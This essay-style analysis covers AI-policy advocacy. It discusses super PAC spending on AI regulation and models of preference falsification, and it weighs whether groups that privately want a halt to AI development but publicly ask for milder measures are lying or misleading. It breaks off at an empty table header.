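| Leading the Future | Oppose rules that "constrain" AI innovation | $125 million from OpenAI's president, his wife, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | A Utah Democrat "fought back against MAGA"; a Texas Republican was a "MAGA warrior" |
| Public First Action | Win AI safety rules and guardrails | $40 million from Anthropic | Support for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas |

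Public First Action paid for such ads through separate super PACs for each party. The filings show that it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The two PACs' ads, like those of Public First Action's rival, seemed to praise or criticize Trump depending on the audience.

This was quite different from the group's stated mission. Chris Stewart, one of its leaders, had said the issue was "whether we'll have meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created", according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Some early ads were closer to that mission. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that the first, in Tennessee, supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and AI. Another warned people in New Jersey that Congress could leave them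 vulnerable to harm from AI, according to *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (2026).

Public First Action sent candidates a questionnaire about transparency, children, jobs, national security and protection for whistleblowers, so they could tell why it was interested in them, but voters who saw only an ad about Trump had no way of knowing. The ads therefore used party loyalty as a proxy issue, as single-issue campaign groups commonly do. Nothing in these reports suggests that Public First Action secretly wanted a halt.

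The donors are also hard to trace. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Someone who sees a Jobs and Democracy ad therefore can't assume that Anthropic paid for it, or easily find out who did.

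The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one New York Democrat, Alex Bores. Jobs and Democracy spent about $13 million supporting him, and he lost. Another commenter on the Transformer article warned that spending on contested primaries can put off potential allies, because people dislike money from undisclosed donors, but nobody seems to have measured how many allies it put off.

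Groups that all wanted stricter rules for technology companies may be able to unite behind a bill on AI regulation, but they chose different candidates. Defending Our Values ran ads for Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, while Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) praises an ad that attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, wanted Democrats to win Congress by campaigning against big technology companies, while Public First Action wanted allies in both parties. Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026) reports that another super PAC, Tomorrow Together, supports AI regulation but spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators.

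### Why researchers on present harms hesitate

Some people who work on AI's present harms don't want extinction-risk groups as allies. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how many effective altruists reason about them. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that if you multiply even a small chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm. As long as such reasoning dominates, they write, "genuine dialogue remains impossible", because one side's method will always override the other's concerns.

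This describes longtermists better than others who fear extinction. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk is above 10% within a decade can consider extinction urgent without thinking about future generations. But Müller and Spielkamp's worry still applies, because a coalition partner who thinks everyone may die will probably give up a rule on biased hiring software to save a rule on dangerous models, whatever their moral theory.

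They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. A halt would threaten that business directly. A group that wants a halt but publicly asks only for more safety research therefore seems to fit the critics' description better than it does, which gives the critics another reason to stay away.

Other critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *AI and the falling sky* makes this argument, and also points to the conflicts of interest that arise when technology leaders direct public debates about ethics. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said in 2023 that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

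*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of this among the public, and its experiments found little sign of it. Reading five news items about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they still thought harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely.

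One contrary result came from the second of the three experiments, in which people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The experiments are also limited because reading five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

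Legislators and funders might still be distracted even if the public isn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's study, which leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The evidence from 2023, when extinction first became a major news story, is mixed. Three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI summit covered subjects related to extinction. But President Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million that August, more than twice its largest earlier grant.

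The cause of any shift in attention is also hard to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by increasing hype and investment, and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it. Warnings of extinction were far more prominent by autumn 2026 than in 2023, but candidates, at least, had not forgotten about present harms. Tech Oversight found that Democratic ads in 136 races for Congress or governor most often linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption.

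None of this addresses campaigners' fear of being used. Present harms can stay in the news while an ally makes a side deal that drops the provisions those campaigners wanted from a bill.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI thinks an organization can be honest about its priorities and still attract allies. He wrote that "most people are fine" with hearing that someone cares mostly about extinction but wants a coalition with artists who have lost work to AI. He also thought PauseAI's name kept it from being vague, because the name states the policy. He offered no evidence about how artists respond, and PauseAI's failed appeal to them didn't test his approach, because it led with copyright. The superintelligence statement is some support for his view, because Gordon-Levitt signed it alongside people whose main fear was extinction. Before a bill reaches a committee, though, such allies would have to tell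 each other which clauses they wouldn't trade away.

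## How one group's silence affects what others say

Allies working on a bill can tell each other privately what they want, but a legislator has to judge the whole field's views mostly from public statements. Suppose five of ten AI safety groups privately want a halt to AI development. If all five say so publicly, the legislator sees an even split. If three of them ask only for audits, only two groups in ten appear to want a halt. Those two then seem more eccentric and have more to lose by staying frank, so they may soften their message too.

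Leahy and Gabe described something like this in 2023, when people they lobbied told them that a halt was a minority view even within AI safety. That may well have been true, but officials couldn't have checked by reading the groups' proposals, because a group that opposes a halt can publish the same proposal as a group that hides its support for one.

### Why people hide what they want

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In his model, a person who privately prefers *x* and publicly supports *y* gets a total benefit of:

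V = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

R is the reputational value of supporting *y*, and it grows as more people support *y*. N is the value of integrity, and it shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula has no term for the resulting policy, because one person among millions hardly affects policy.

An example with invented numbers shows why people wait for each other to speak. A think tank director wants a halt. Saying so would do 10 points of harm to the director's reputation if no other group had said it, and 2 points less for each group that had. Hiding the view does 5 points of harm to the director's self-respect. The director therefore stays quiet when two other groups have spoken, because speaking would do 6 points of harm, but speaks when three have, because the harm falls to 4.

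If many people are waiting in this way, a government can look secure until shortly before it falls. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, predicted victory in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe, where he said people who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising.

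The theory is hard to test after the event, since people who have just seen a government fall have good reason to say they always hated it. The penalties for speaking out also differ. An East German dissident could go to prison, while a policy analyst who calls for a halt risks losing a grant or an invitation, or being mocked. And an AI group may keep quiet as a strategy rather than under pressure, but other groups can't see the reason, so its silence affects them in the same way.

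### The spiral of silence

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a similar theory in 1974. She thought people fear isolation and constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered speak less, so their opinion seems rarer than it is, and others who share it fall silent too.

Later studies found an effect, but usually a small one. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak was .10. If half of people feel supported and half speak up, that means about 55% of those who feel supported speak up, compared with 45% of the rest. The effect was no weaker online. It was largest, at .34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affect them directly. Under the same assumptions,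 that would mean about 67% of those who feel supported speak up, compared with 33% of the rest.

Most of this research compares people at one point in time, so it can show that those who feel outnumbered say less, but not that their silence then leads others to say less. Matthes, in *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*, surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and found that changes in how people perceived the climate of opinion were associated with changes in how much they spoke.

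AI safety is a small field whose members are often friends, which suggests that one group's silence has a larger effect on what others say. The effect may be smaller, though, because few people in the field have experienced a dangerous AI directly, as people experience losing a job. Organizations also have boards and communications plans, so they may resist social pressure better than individuals, or give in to it more systematically.

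### Correcting a mistaken impression

If people stay quiet because they underestimate how many others agree, telling them the true number should help. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested this in Saudi Arabia, where a woman needed a male guardian's approval to work. The sample was 500 married men in Riyadh (J-PAL, *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*). The great majority privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed.

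The researchers told a random half of the men the true level of support. These men were more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two groups differed only in what they had learned about other men's views.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in the same city, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns in answers about how mothers' jobs affect their families. A survey of the AI field might similarly find that most people favour "slowing down" without revealing that they disagree about every bill that would do it.

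An anonymous survey could make staff at AI policy groups more or less frank about wanting a halt. If they guess that 20% of their peers want one and the survey finds 60%, more of those who want a halt will probably say so. If it finds 10%, some who now speak may stop. Legislators would be better informed in both cases, so even people who expect to dislike the result have reason to support the survey.

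### Ten organizations and one gap

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed that a group's behaviour can change completely when one member changes slightly. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, no one joins the person who broke the window.

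The same thing can happen with ten organizations that all want a halt and are deciding whether to say so.

| Thresholds of the ten groups | Groups that speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0 to 9, but the groups at 3 and 4 actually oppose a halt | 3 |

In the second row, one group has become slightly more cautious, perhaps because of a new press officer. Nine groups now stay silent, so a reporter would think that one organization is extreme and the other nine are sensible, even though all ten want the same thing as before.

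The model assumes that each group either speaks or doesn't, can see what all the others do, gives every speaker equal weight and follows its threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed the last assumption by letting people sometimes act before their threshold or fail to act after it. A little of this randomness removed most of the fragility. Suppose each of the two groups with threshold 2 has a 10% chance every month of speaking one step early, and no group ever retracts its statement. The chance that at least one of them speaks within a year is 92%, and then all the others follow. So a gap like this may only delay frankness, though delay matters a lot to people who expect superintelligence in a few years.

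AI groups differ from the citizens in Kuran's model in other ways. Several, including MIRI and ControlAI, already speak out without waiting for others. But a cautious think tank may not count them, because it compares itself with other think tanks, and it can't see what they say in private meetings with senators. A group may also feel less need to speak once others do, since somebody is already making the case. And an organization that is one of only ten can affect the outcome, unlike a single citizen, so it may speak up even if doing so hurts its reputation.

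The most important difference is that some silent groups disagree. In the third row of the table, three groups speak and seven don't. Two of the seven oppose a halt, and the other five want one but are waiting for more groups to speak first, which never happens. An observer would be wrong to assume that all seven are hiding their views, or that none are. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and this applies equally to critics who suspect that most groups secretly want a halt and to officials who assume that most are content.

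### Shlegeris's case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says he works as a moderate mostly because he and Redwood are especially well suited to it. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he says he spends most of his time on cheap measures AI companies could adopt to reduce risk, and on persuading them to spend a little more. He is excited about many radical projects and can imagine working on them himself. But he attributes most of the remaining difference between his strategy and that of pause campaigners to genuine disagreement about the risks and which measures would help.

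In the essay, Shlegeris mainly argues that talking to AI company staff keeps his thinking accurate. They know a great deal about AI, so they notice weak arguments and judge him harshly for them. He makes specific requests and can see whether people act on them. He doesn't have to attract attention, sound more confident than he is or keep awkward allies happy, and he expects the conversations to change his mind. People who campaign for a halt mostly address politicians and members of the public who know little about AI, and Shlegeris thinks many such campaigners become sloppy. He accepts that moderates can grow too friendly with the companies, and he doesn't claim that these advantages show his strategy is right.

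Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing things that sound moderate. He cited an Open Philanthropy forecast whose median date for human-level AI was 2050 and an Open Philanthropy report that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Others corrected his description of the report, and he accepted the correction. The forecast was also closer to his own view than he implied. It gave roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while his comments at the time suggested about 50%. Another commenter pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods, which is what the essay recommends.

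Another objection seems harder to answer. Almost every advantage Shlegeris lists would apply even more strongly to a physicist, so the argument is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is easier to work out what a company could do with few resources than how to change the way governments handle AI, and people naturally reason better about easier questions. One defender of the essay first denied that the questions differed much, then withdrew the claim as about half wrong. A PauseAI volunteer also disputed the essay's picture of activists, describing a campaign over Google DeepMind's testing commitments whose organizers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted that it was hard to have real two-way conversations with people at the labs.

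One advantage Shlegeris lists is that he can say most of his controversial things privately to the people who need to hear them. This probably makes those conversations more honest, but it disadvantages everyone else. A legislator or a nervous think tank can't hear what is said in them, so an expert can be very frank in private without adding to the number of people who seem to hold the view.

### What a dominant funder can do

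A large funder can make many groups more cautious at once. If every threshold in the first row of the table rises by one, no group has a threshold of zero, so nobody speaks.

Oliver Habryka has accused Open Philanthropy of influencing what others say. He said that people who wanted its money for work on long-term risks had to seem unlikely to embarrass it or to say anything weird or controversial. By his account, the funder never stated this condition because doing so would itself cause embarrassment, and people who missed the hint got less money. Habryka warned that some of this was speculation. He also has a stake in the matter, because he said his own organization could no longer get the funder's support.

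Another participant, who was more comfortable with political caution than Habryka, said the funder had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. The participant thought the funder would defend this by saying that the messengers were too inexperienced, and that it had eased off over time. A third participant doubted that the pattern of technical grants was evidence of a blacklist, since the funder had few staff working on such grants and the field offered few exciting projects.

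These accounts rest mostly on private conversations and on which groups stopped receiving grants. There is also evidence against a general rule of silence. The Center for AI Safety had received Open Philanthropy's money before it published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Shlegeris said he had never felt pressure from the funder's AI researchers to play down his concerns. Even without such a rule, a group that gets 70% of its budget from one source has reason to avoid any remark that might put that money at risk if it can't tell which ones would.

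### Punishing the people who speak

Critics who want more frankness can also discourage it by using people's frank statements against them. In 2023 ControlAI used Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to attack Anthropic's scaling policy. In the argument that followed, one participant objected that this gave the heads of AI companies a reason to be less clear about the risk of extinction. Another replied that people who impose a risk on the whole world should say how large they think it is, whatever the consequences, and that the public shouldn't have to make honesty comfortable for them.

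The reply is right about what executives owe the public, but it doesn't address the prediction about what they will do. Amodei kept giving similar estimates in later years, so the attack didn't silence him, though nobody knows what less outspoken executives learned from it. Critics can reduce the problem by quoting estimates accurately and pressing silent companies at least as hard as candid ones. They can then condemn a company for building something it considers dangerous without punishing it most for admitting the danger.

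### Norms that would make views easier to count

The simplest proposal is for each organization to publish the policy it would choose alongside the one it thinks can pass. A think tank might write, "We would prefer an international halt. We are asking for audits because we think Congress could pass them this year." A group that wants audits but opposes a halt would state its opposition, and legislators could then tell the two groups apart. This works best if many groups do it together, because a group that does it alone gives opponents a quotation to use against it and gets little in return.

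Some groups will have good reasons not to say whether they want a halt. They can say "we don't discuss our position on a halt", which at least tells listeners that something is missing. But this keeps their position private only if groups that don't want a halt sometimes refuse to answer too. A looser standard is to speak so that listeners would not be surprised if they later learned everything the speaker believed. Under this standard, an adviser can spend most of a meeting on bioweapons, as long as they also say they are more afraid of losing control of AI and invite questions about it.

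Disclosing funders helps people judge how many independent opinions they are hearing. If eight of ten groups call a halt unrealistic and the same foundation funds six of the eight, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same is true when one donor funds most of the groups demanding a halt. Groups should also publish any limits a grant places on what they say, and funders could promise in writing not to penalize grantees for stating their views on policy. This would be hard to enforce, since a funder can give another reason for not renewing a grant, but grantees could cite the promise if a funder pressured them.

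Finally, groups can arrange to speak at the same time. An organizer collects signatures in confidence and publishes them only if enough people sign. In the second row of the table, where one group speaks and nine wait, a pledge that takes effect at three signatures would be enough to get all ten to speak. The groups with thresholds 0, 2 and 2 could all sign, since each would speak alongside two others, and the remaining seven would follow one by one. The 2023 statement on extinction and the 2025 statement on superintelligence gave their signatories some of this protection by presenting many names together.

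A joint statement usually has to be short or vague to attract many signatures, so it should link to each signatory's own position. It can also pressure people to endorse a stronger view than they hold. Kuran's model applies equally to someone who privately doubts that AI will cause extinction but works among people who are sure of it, and some newcomers to AI safety complain that doubters feel unwelcome. If everyone else in an office signs a call for a halt, the last person asked may sign only to avoid an argument. An organizer could guard against this by first holding an anonymous vote and publishing the full result, including the number of no votes.

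## When softening a goal is dishonest

Someone might vote for a halt to AI development in an anonymous survey, then visit a senator and talk only about audits. Whether the visit was dishonest depends on what the visitor said, what they meant the senator to believe, and what the senator was entitled to expect of them. Philosophers' distinctions between these things are useful here because people arguing about AI advocacy often call several different acts "lying".

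### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying is traditionally defined as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to mislead his guards, telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there.

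Deliberately misleading someone means saying something true in order to give them a false belief. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) imagines a person who wants to pass for an expert on statistics. Claiming to be one would be a lie, but mentioning an appearance on a United Nations statistics panel might be true and have the same effect.

Selective emphasis can mislead in the same way. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) note that one of them, a bridge player, could say he reached the finals of a world championship without mentioning that a tenth of the pairs get that far. An AI group could likewise list five dangers and put the one it fears most last. But every speaker has to leave things out, so emphasis is deceptive only when the speaker means it to create a false impression.

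Withholding, or not volunteering information, can't be a lie on the traditional definition, because lying requires a statement. Some philosophers also say it isn't deception if it leaves the listener ignorant rather than mistaken. For example, a senator who has never wondered whether a group wants a halt is ignorant of its view, but one who concludes from its mild brochures that it opposes a halt is mistaken.

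Silence can amount to a statement when everyone knows what it means. In a 1987 California case, a court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer, so he was guilty of perjury. Silence may also deceive when the listener has a right to expect disclosure. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a tax adviser knows of an exemption but doesn't mention it, so the client assumes there is none. A review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether this is always deception, since the adviser may not intend the client to believe anything false. Either way, the adviser has failed in a duty to the client.

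### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many of the people Leahy and Gabe spoke to allowed themselves to be tactical as long as they told no outright lies. That rule makes sense only if misleading is morally better than lying. In *Just go ahead and lie*, Saul (2012) argues that it usually isn't, so someone who feels they must deceive might as well lie.

*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) sets out Saul's reasoning about whether lying is morally different from misleading. If it is, the difference must come from the outcome, the motive or the method. A liar and a misleader can have the same motive and produce the same false belief, which leaves only the method. Saul thinks the choice of method matters no more than a murderer's choice between a knife and a gun, though Saul makes an exception for testimony under oath.

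Barber replies that method sometimes matters a great deal. If you want someone's bicycle, asking for it is better than stealing it, even if you would get the bicycle either way, because theft abuses the practice of ownership. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin similarly argues that lying damages the communication people need to treat each other morally. Barber accepts her argument but thinks that openly hinting at something false also abuses communication, and calls both acts dishonest. Planting false clues is deceptive but not dishonest in this sense, because the person planting them isn't openly telling anyone anything.

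Scholars disagree about whether lying or misleading is worse. Clea Rees argues in *Better lie* that misleading is usually worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means. Sam Berstler thinks lying is worse, because liars treat other speakers of their language unfairly. Emanuel Viebahn objects that some lies aren't unfair in this way and that other differences between lying and misleading matter too. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that misleading truths do more harm overall than lies, because people use them more when they are harder to detect and punished less.

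A rule against outright lies still permits misleading answers that are literally true. In a 1973 Supreme Court case, a lawyer had asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, and didn't mention his own. The court held that this was not perjury, because the lawyer should have noticed and asked again. Suppose a senator asks a think tank whether it wants a pause. It does, but the director says, "We're asking Congress for audits." A trained lawyer might catch the evasion, but a senator with 15 minutes probably won't, and the answer will then have the same effect on the senator's vote as a no.

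### Leahy and Alfour's broader definition

Leahy and Gabe went further than Saul, holding that people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably gives others false ones, whatever their intentions. In the most upvoted reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that people don't use the word that way and that "mislead" would have been fairer. Eric Neyman, a colleague of Paul Christiano, wrote in the comments on *Lying is cowardice not strategy* that accusing someone of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible, because nobody can then take that person's words at face value.

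Alfour later explained that he calls any communication a lie if it predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omissions, misdirection and even accidents. He thought some lies were acceptable, such as lying to a murderer who is looking for your friend or to strangers who pry into your private life. He reserved "liar" for someone with a predictable pattern of lying.

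Alfour has some support for including omissions in his definition, since the psychologist Paul Ekman also counts withholding information as lying. But Ekman requires an intention to deceive, and Alfour doesn't. A reader asked Alfour who has to be able to predict the false belief. If it is the speaker, nobody can lie by accident, and if it is the listener, the listener would discount the statement and not be fooled. Another reader pointed out that employees often know confidential things that affect their opinions, and it isn't clear what they could honestly say under this definition.

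The definition also fits badly with the original essay, which accused people of "lying for personal gain", a claim about motive. Most readers take "lying" to mean deceiving on purpose. Applying the word to people who didn't intend to deceive will predictably mislead those readers, which makes it a lie by Alfour's own standard.

Leahy and Gabe's essay also offers a narrower test that works better. They condemn saying things mainly to mislead people about what you believe in order to gain influence. Saul would call this deliberate misleading and consider it about as bad as lying. Leahy and Gabe are therefore right that avoiding literal falsehoods is not enough. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* similarly notes that people seldom need to lie outright, since they can mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

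### The case for concealment

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian philosopher, judged acts by how much they add to general happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argued that lying is usually wrong because it harms the person misled and weakens people's trust in each other's word. A voter who is asked how they voted in a secret ballot might be right to answer falsely, because distrust of such answers only helps to keep the ballot secret. Everyone could know and follow a rule that allows these false answers.

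Sidgwick thought that some acts might be right only while they stayed rare, because they would do harm if many people did them. He concluded that it may be right to do, and privately recommend, something it would be wrong to advocate openly. He added that this opinion should itself be kept "comparatively secret". Philosophers call the doctrine esoteric morality, and Bernard Williams mocked it as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

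De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences must accept that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. The Polish version of their paper, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2013), gives an example that closely resembles moderation. Suppose that well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can do without, but hearing this makes most of them cynical about morality. If asking for 10% of their income raises more money, advocates should ask for 10% in public. They should also give more themselves, and tell the truth to the rare friend who would act on it.

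In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Bryan Caplan suspects Peter Singer of following this advice, because Singer now asks the public for roughly 10% and hasn't explained why he changed his mind. But Singer argued for a much stricter standard in a 1972 essay that anyone can still read. He and de Lazari-Radek also published their defence of secrecy under their own names, though Sidgwick might have advised against doing so.

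The threat of extinction makes the argument for concealment much stronger. Most people think you may lie to a murderer to save one life, and very few agree with the theologian Paul Griffiths, who thinks lying is wrong even to stop someone from killing a million people. If hiding its real aim let a group reduce the risk of extinction by one chance in 10,000, it would save an average of 800,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people. A senator who voted for audits under a false impression has lost little by comparison, and is also among the people the group is trying to save. If superintelligence is a few years away, there may be no time to persuade the public first. An advocate who still refuses to deceive seems to value a clear conscience above other people's lives.

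Leahy and Gabe said that people should be honest even when they think it raises the chance of doom. But they mostly argued from consequences, saying that deception harms potential allies and that people copy their leaders. Those are reasons to doubt that honesty raises the risk. Someone who has already weighed these effects and still concludes that it does can't use them to decide what to do.

### The case against

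In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it has to stay secret to succeed, because everyone would resist it if it were announced. A group fails this test if its principle is "we will hide our wish for a halt, because legislators would reject our audits if they knew". Kant didn't think that passing the test proved an action just, since a powerful enough ruler can announce an injustice and carry it out anyway.

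Some harmless plans, such as surprise parties and unannounced safety inspections, also fail if people announce them. Sissela Bok's test in *Lying* (1978) handles these cases better. Someone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons for and against the lie, and finally ask what a public of reasonable people would say about it. Bok allows deceptive practices that citizens can debate and agree to in advance, such as unmarked police cars. Safety inspectors can likewise publish a rule that they will arrive without warning, and companies can see why it is needed.

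The public is unlikely to agree that advocates may hide their goals whenever they think the stakes are high enough. By the same rule, an executive who thinks China must not build superintelligence first could hide how dangerous the company's own models are, and so could an official. The public would then have to guess who was deceiving it for good reasons.

Sidgwick's conditions also count against concealment in AI. He held that an act that is right for one person is right for everyone relevantly like them, and he allowed secret exceptions only where the person could expect few others to do the same. But many groups believe the fate of the world depends on AI, so none can assume it will be the only one hiding something. He also expected concealment to damage a person's habit of telling the truth, and thought a conscientious person could "very rarely" be sure such an exception would do no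 harm. In the *Methods of Ethics*, he observed that common sense had already turned against telling falsehoods for the good of religion.

Citizens are also entitled to decide on the real question. One of Bok's examples is the 1964 presidential election, in which Lyndon Johnson campaigned as the candidate of peace while his administration was preparing to escalate the war in Vietnam, so voters had no chance to approve or reject the escalation. An advocacy group has far less power than a president, and legislators can read the bill for themselves. But if the group expects audits to make a later halt easier, a legislator who doesn't know this can't consider it when deciding whether to support the audits.

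High stakes also make mistakes more costly. Suppose a group is 80% sure that a halt would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If it is wrong, a halt would raise the risk by two points, perhaps by moving development to a more reckless country. On average, a halt then lowers the risk by:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points

Now suppose that open debate would reveal the mistake half the time, early enough to prevent the halt. The average benefit rises to:

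0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 points

On these invented figures, concealment is worthwhile only if it makes a halt more than one and a half times as likely. Multiplying the benefit and the harm by 1,000 doesn't change that ratio, so high stakes alone don't justify secrecy. The group's confidence matters much more. If it were 99% sure, concealment would only need to make a halt about 1% more likely. But a group that hides its aim avoids the criticism that would show whether its confidence is justified.

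Defenders of esoteric morality can accept all this and still say that concealment would be right in some rare case. Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer by defending the view that moral rules must be fit for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that building publicity into the definition of morality avoids the most important practical question, which is what a person should do. This debate gives an AI group little practical help, because showing that secrecy could be right in principle doesn't show that the group is facing such a case.

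### Whether public debate requires sincerity

John Rawls argued that citizens who want to impose a law on everyone owe each other reasons that people with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. In a 1997 essay, he wrote that using political power is proper only when people sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for it are sufficient, though they may also have other reasons.

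Micah Schwartzman defended this demand for sincerity in 2011. He argued that if people offer reasons they don't believe, nobody can examine the reasons that actually persuade them, and public debate becomes worse at correcting mistakes. Gerald Gaus held instead that a law is justified when all citizens have good enough reasons of their own to accept it, even if their reasons differ, which makes the proposer's sincerity less important. Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that people who pretend to care about the public good have to propose things that can plausibly serve it.

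Rawls's standard is useful for judging proxy issues. Suppose an advocate argues for testing AI models because they could help someone build a bioweapon, but fears an AI takeover more. The advocate meets the standard if the danger of bioweapons would justify the tests by itself. If the advocate privately thinks the tests would be too expensive without the threat of a takeover, legislators are hearing a reason the advocate considers inadequate. Part of Habryka's complaint about ControlAI's deepfakes campaign was similar.

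But Rawls's standard concerns the reasons for a particular law, so it misses some kinds of concealment. A group could meet it by giving legislators a sincere and sufficient reason for audits, and could still fail Bok's test by hiding that it plans to use the audits to achieve a halt.

### Whether duties depend on the job

Sidgwick recognized in *Practical Ethics* that professions have their own special duties, but he thought these duties differed mostly in details. In AI, they differ mainly in how much each person has to disclose without being asked.

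Scientists have to volunteer a lot of information because their listeners often can't check the facts. A researcher who tells a committee only the findings that support a bill misleads it, even if every finding is accurate. In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said scientists had to balance being effective against being honest, and hoped they could be both. A scientist can decline to recommend a policy, but shouldn't tell a committee that extinction risk is lower than they believe it is.

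Paid advocates can leave out more, because everyone knows they represent a client. That knowledge doesn't fully protect listeners, though. Sidgwick observed that jurors know a barrister has to defend the client, yet a skilful one can still convince them that the barrister sincerely believes in the client's innocence. Lobbyists don't have to reveal their own opinions, but they should say whom they represent and not misstate what that client wants. Carson thinks two cynical negotiators don't lie when they misstate their limits, because neither is inviting the other to trust the statement. Lobbyists might claim that they too are negotiating and that nobody expects the whole truth from them, but this defence doesn't fit when a senator relies on their word.

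Company executives have legitimate secrets, such as unreleased products and security flaws. They also owe information to investors, and Schauer and Zeckhauser note that American securities law penalizes leaving out "material" facts. An executive who thinks the company's product could kill millions of people has an especially strong reason to warn the public, which would bear the risk without owning shares in the company.

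Britain's Nolan Principles for public life include the rule that "holders of public office should be truthful". Barber thinks this is best read as covering everything officials convey, including hints. Officials can keep military secrets under laws that the public has had a chance to debate, but an official who secretly wants to halt AI development has no such permission to disguise the advice they give a minister on AI.

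Funders rarely speak to legislators themselves, so their duties are mostly to their grantees and their grantees' audiences. A funder should be honest with its grantees about what it expects of them, since they plan their work around those expectations, and it shouldn't hide that it is paying them.

### Five ways to soften a goal

The table applies these tests to a group that wants a pause in AI development and campaigns for something milder.

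| What the group does | Is it a lie on the traditional definition? | Does it deceive? | Could the group defend the practice in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
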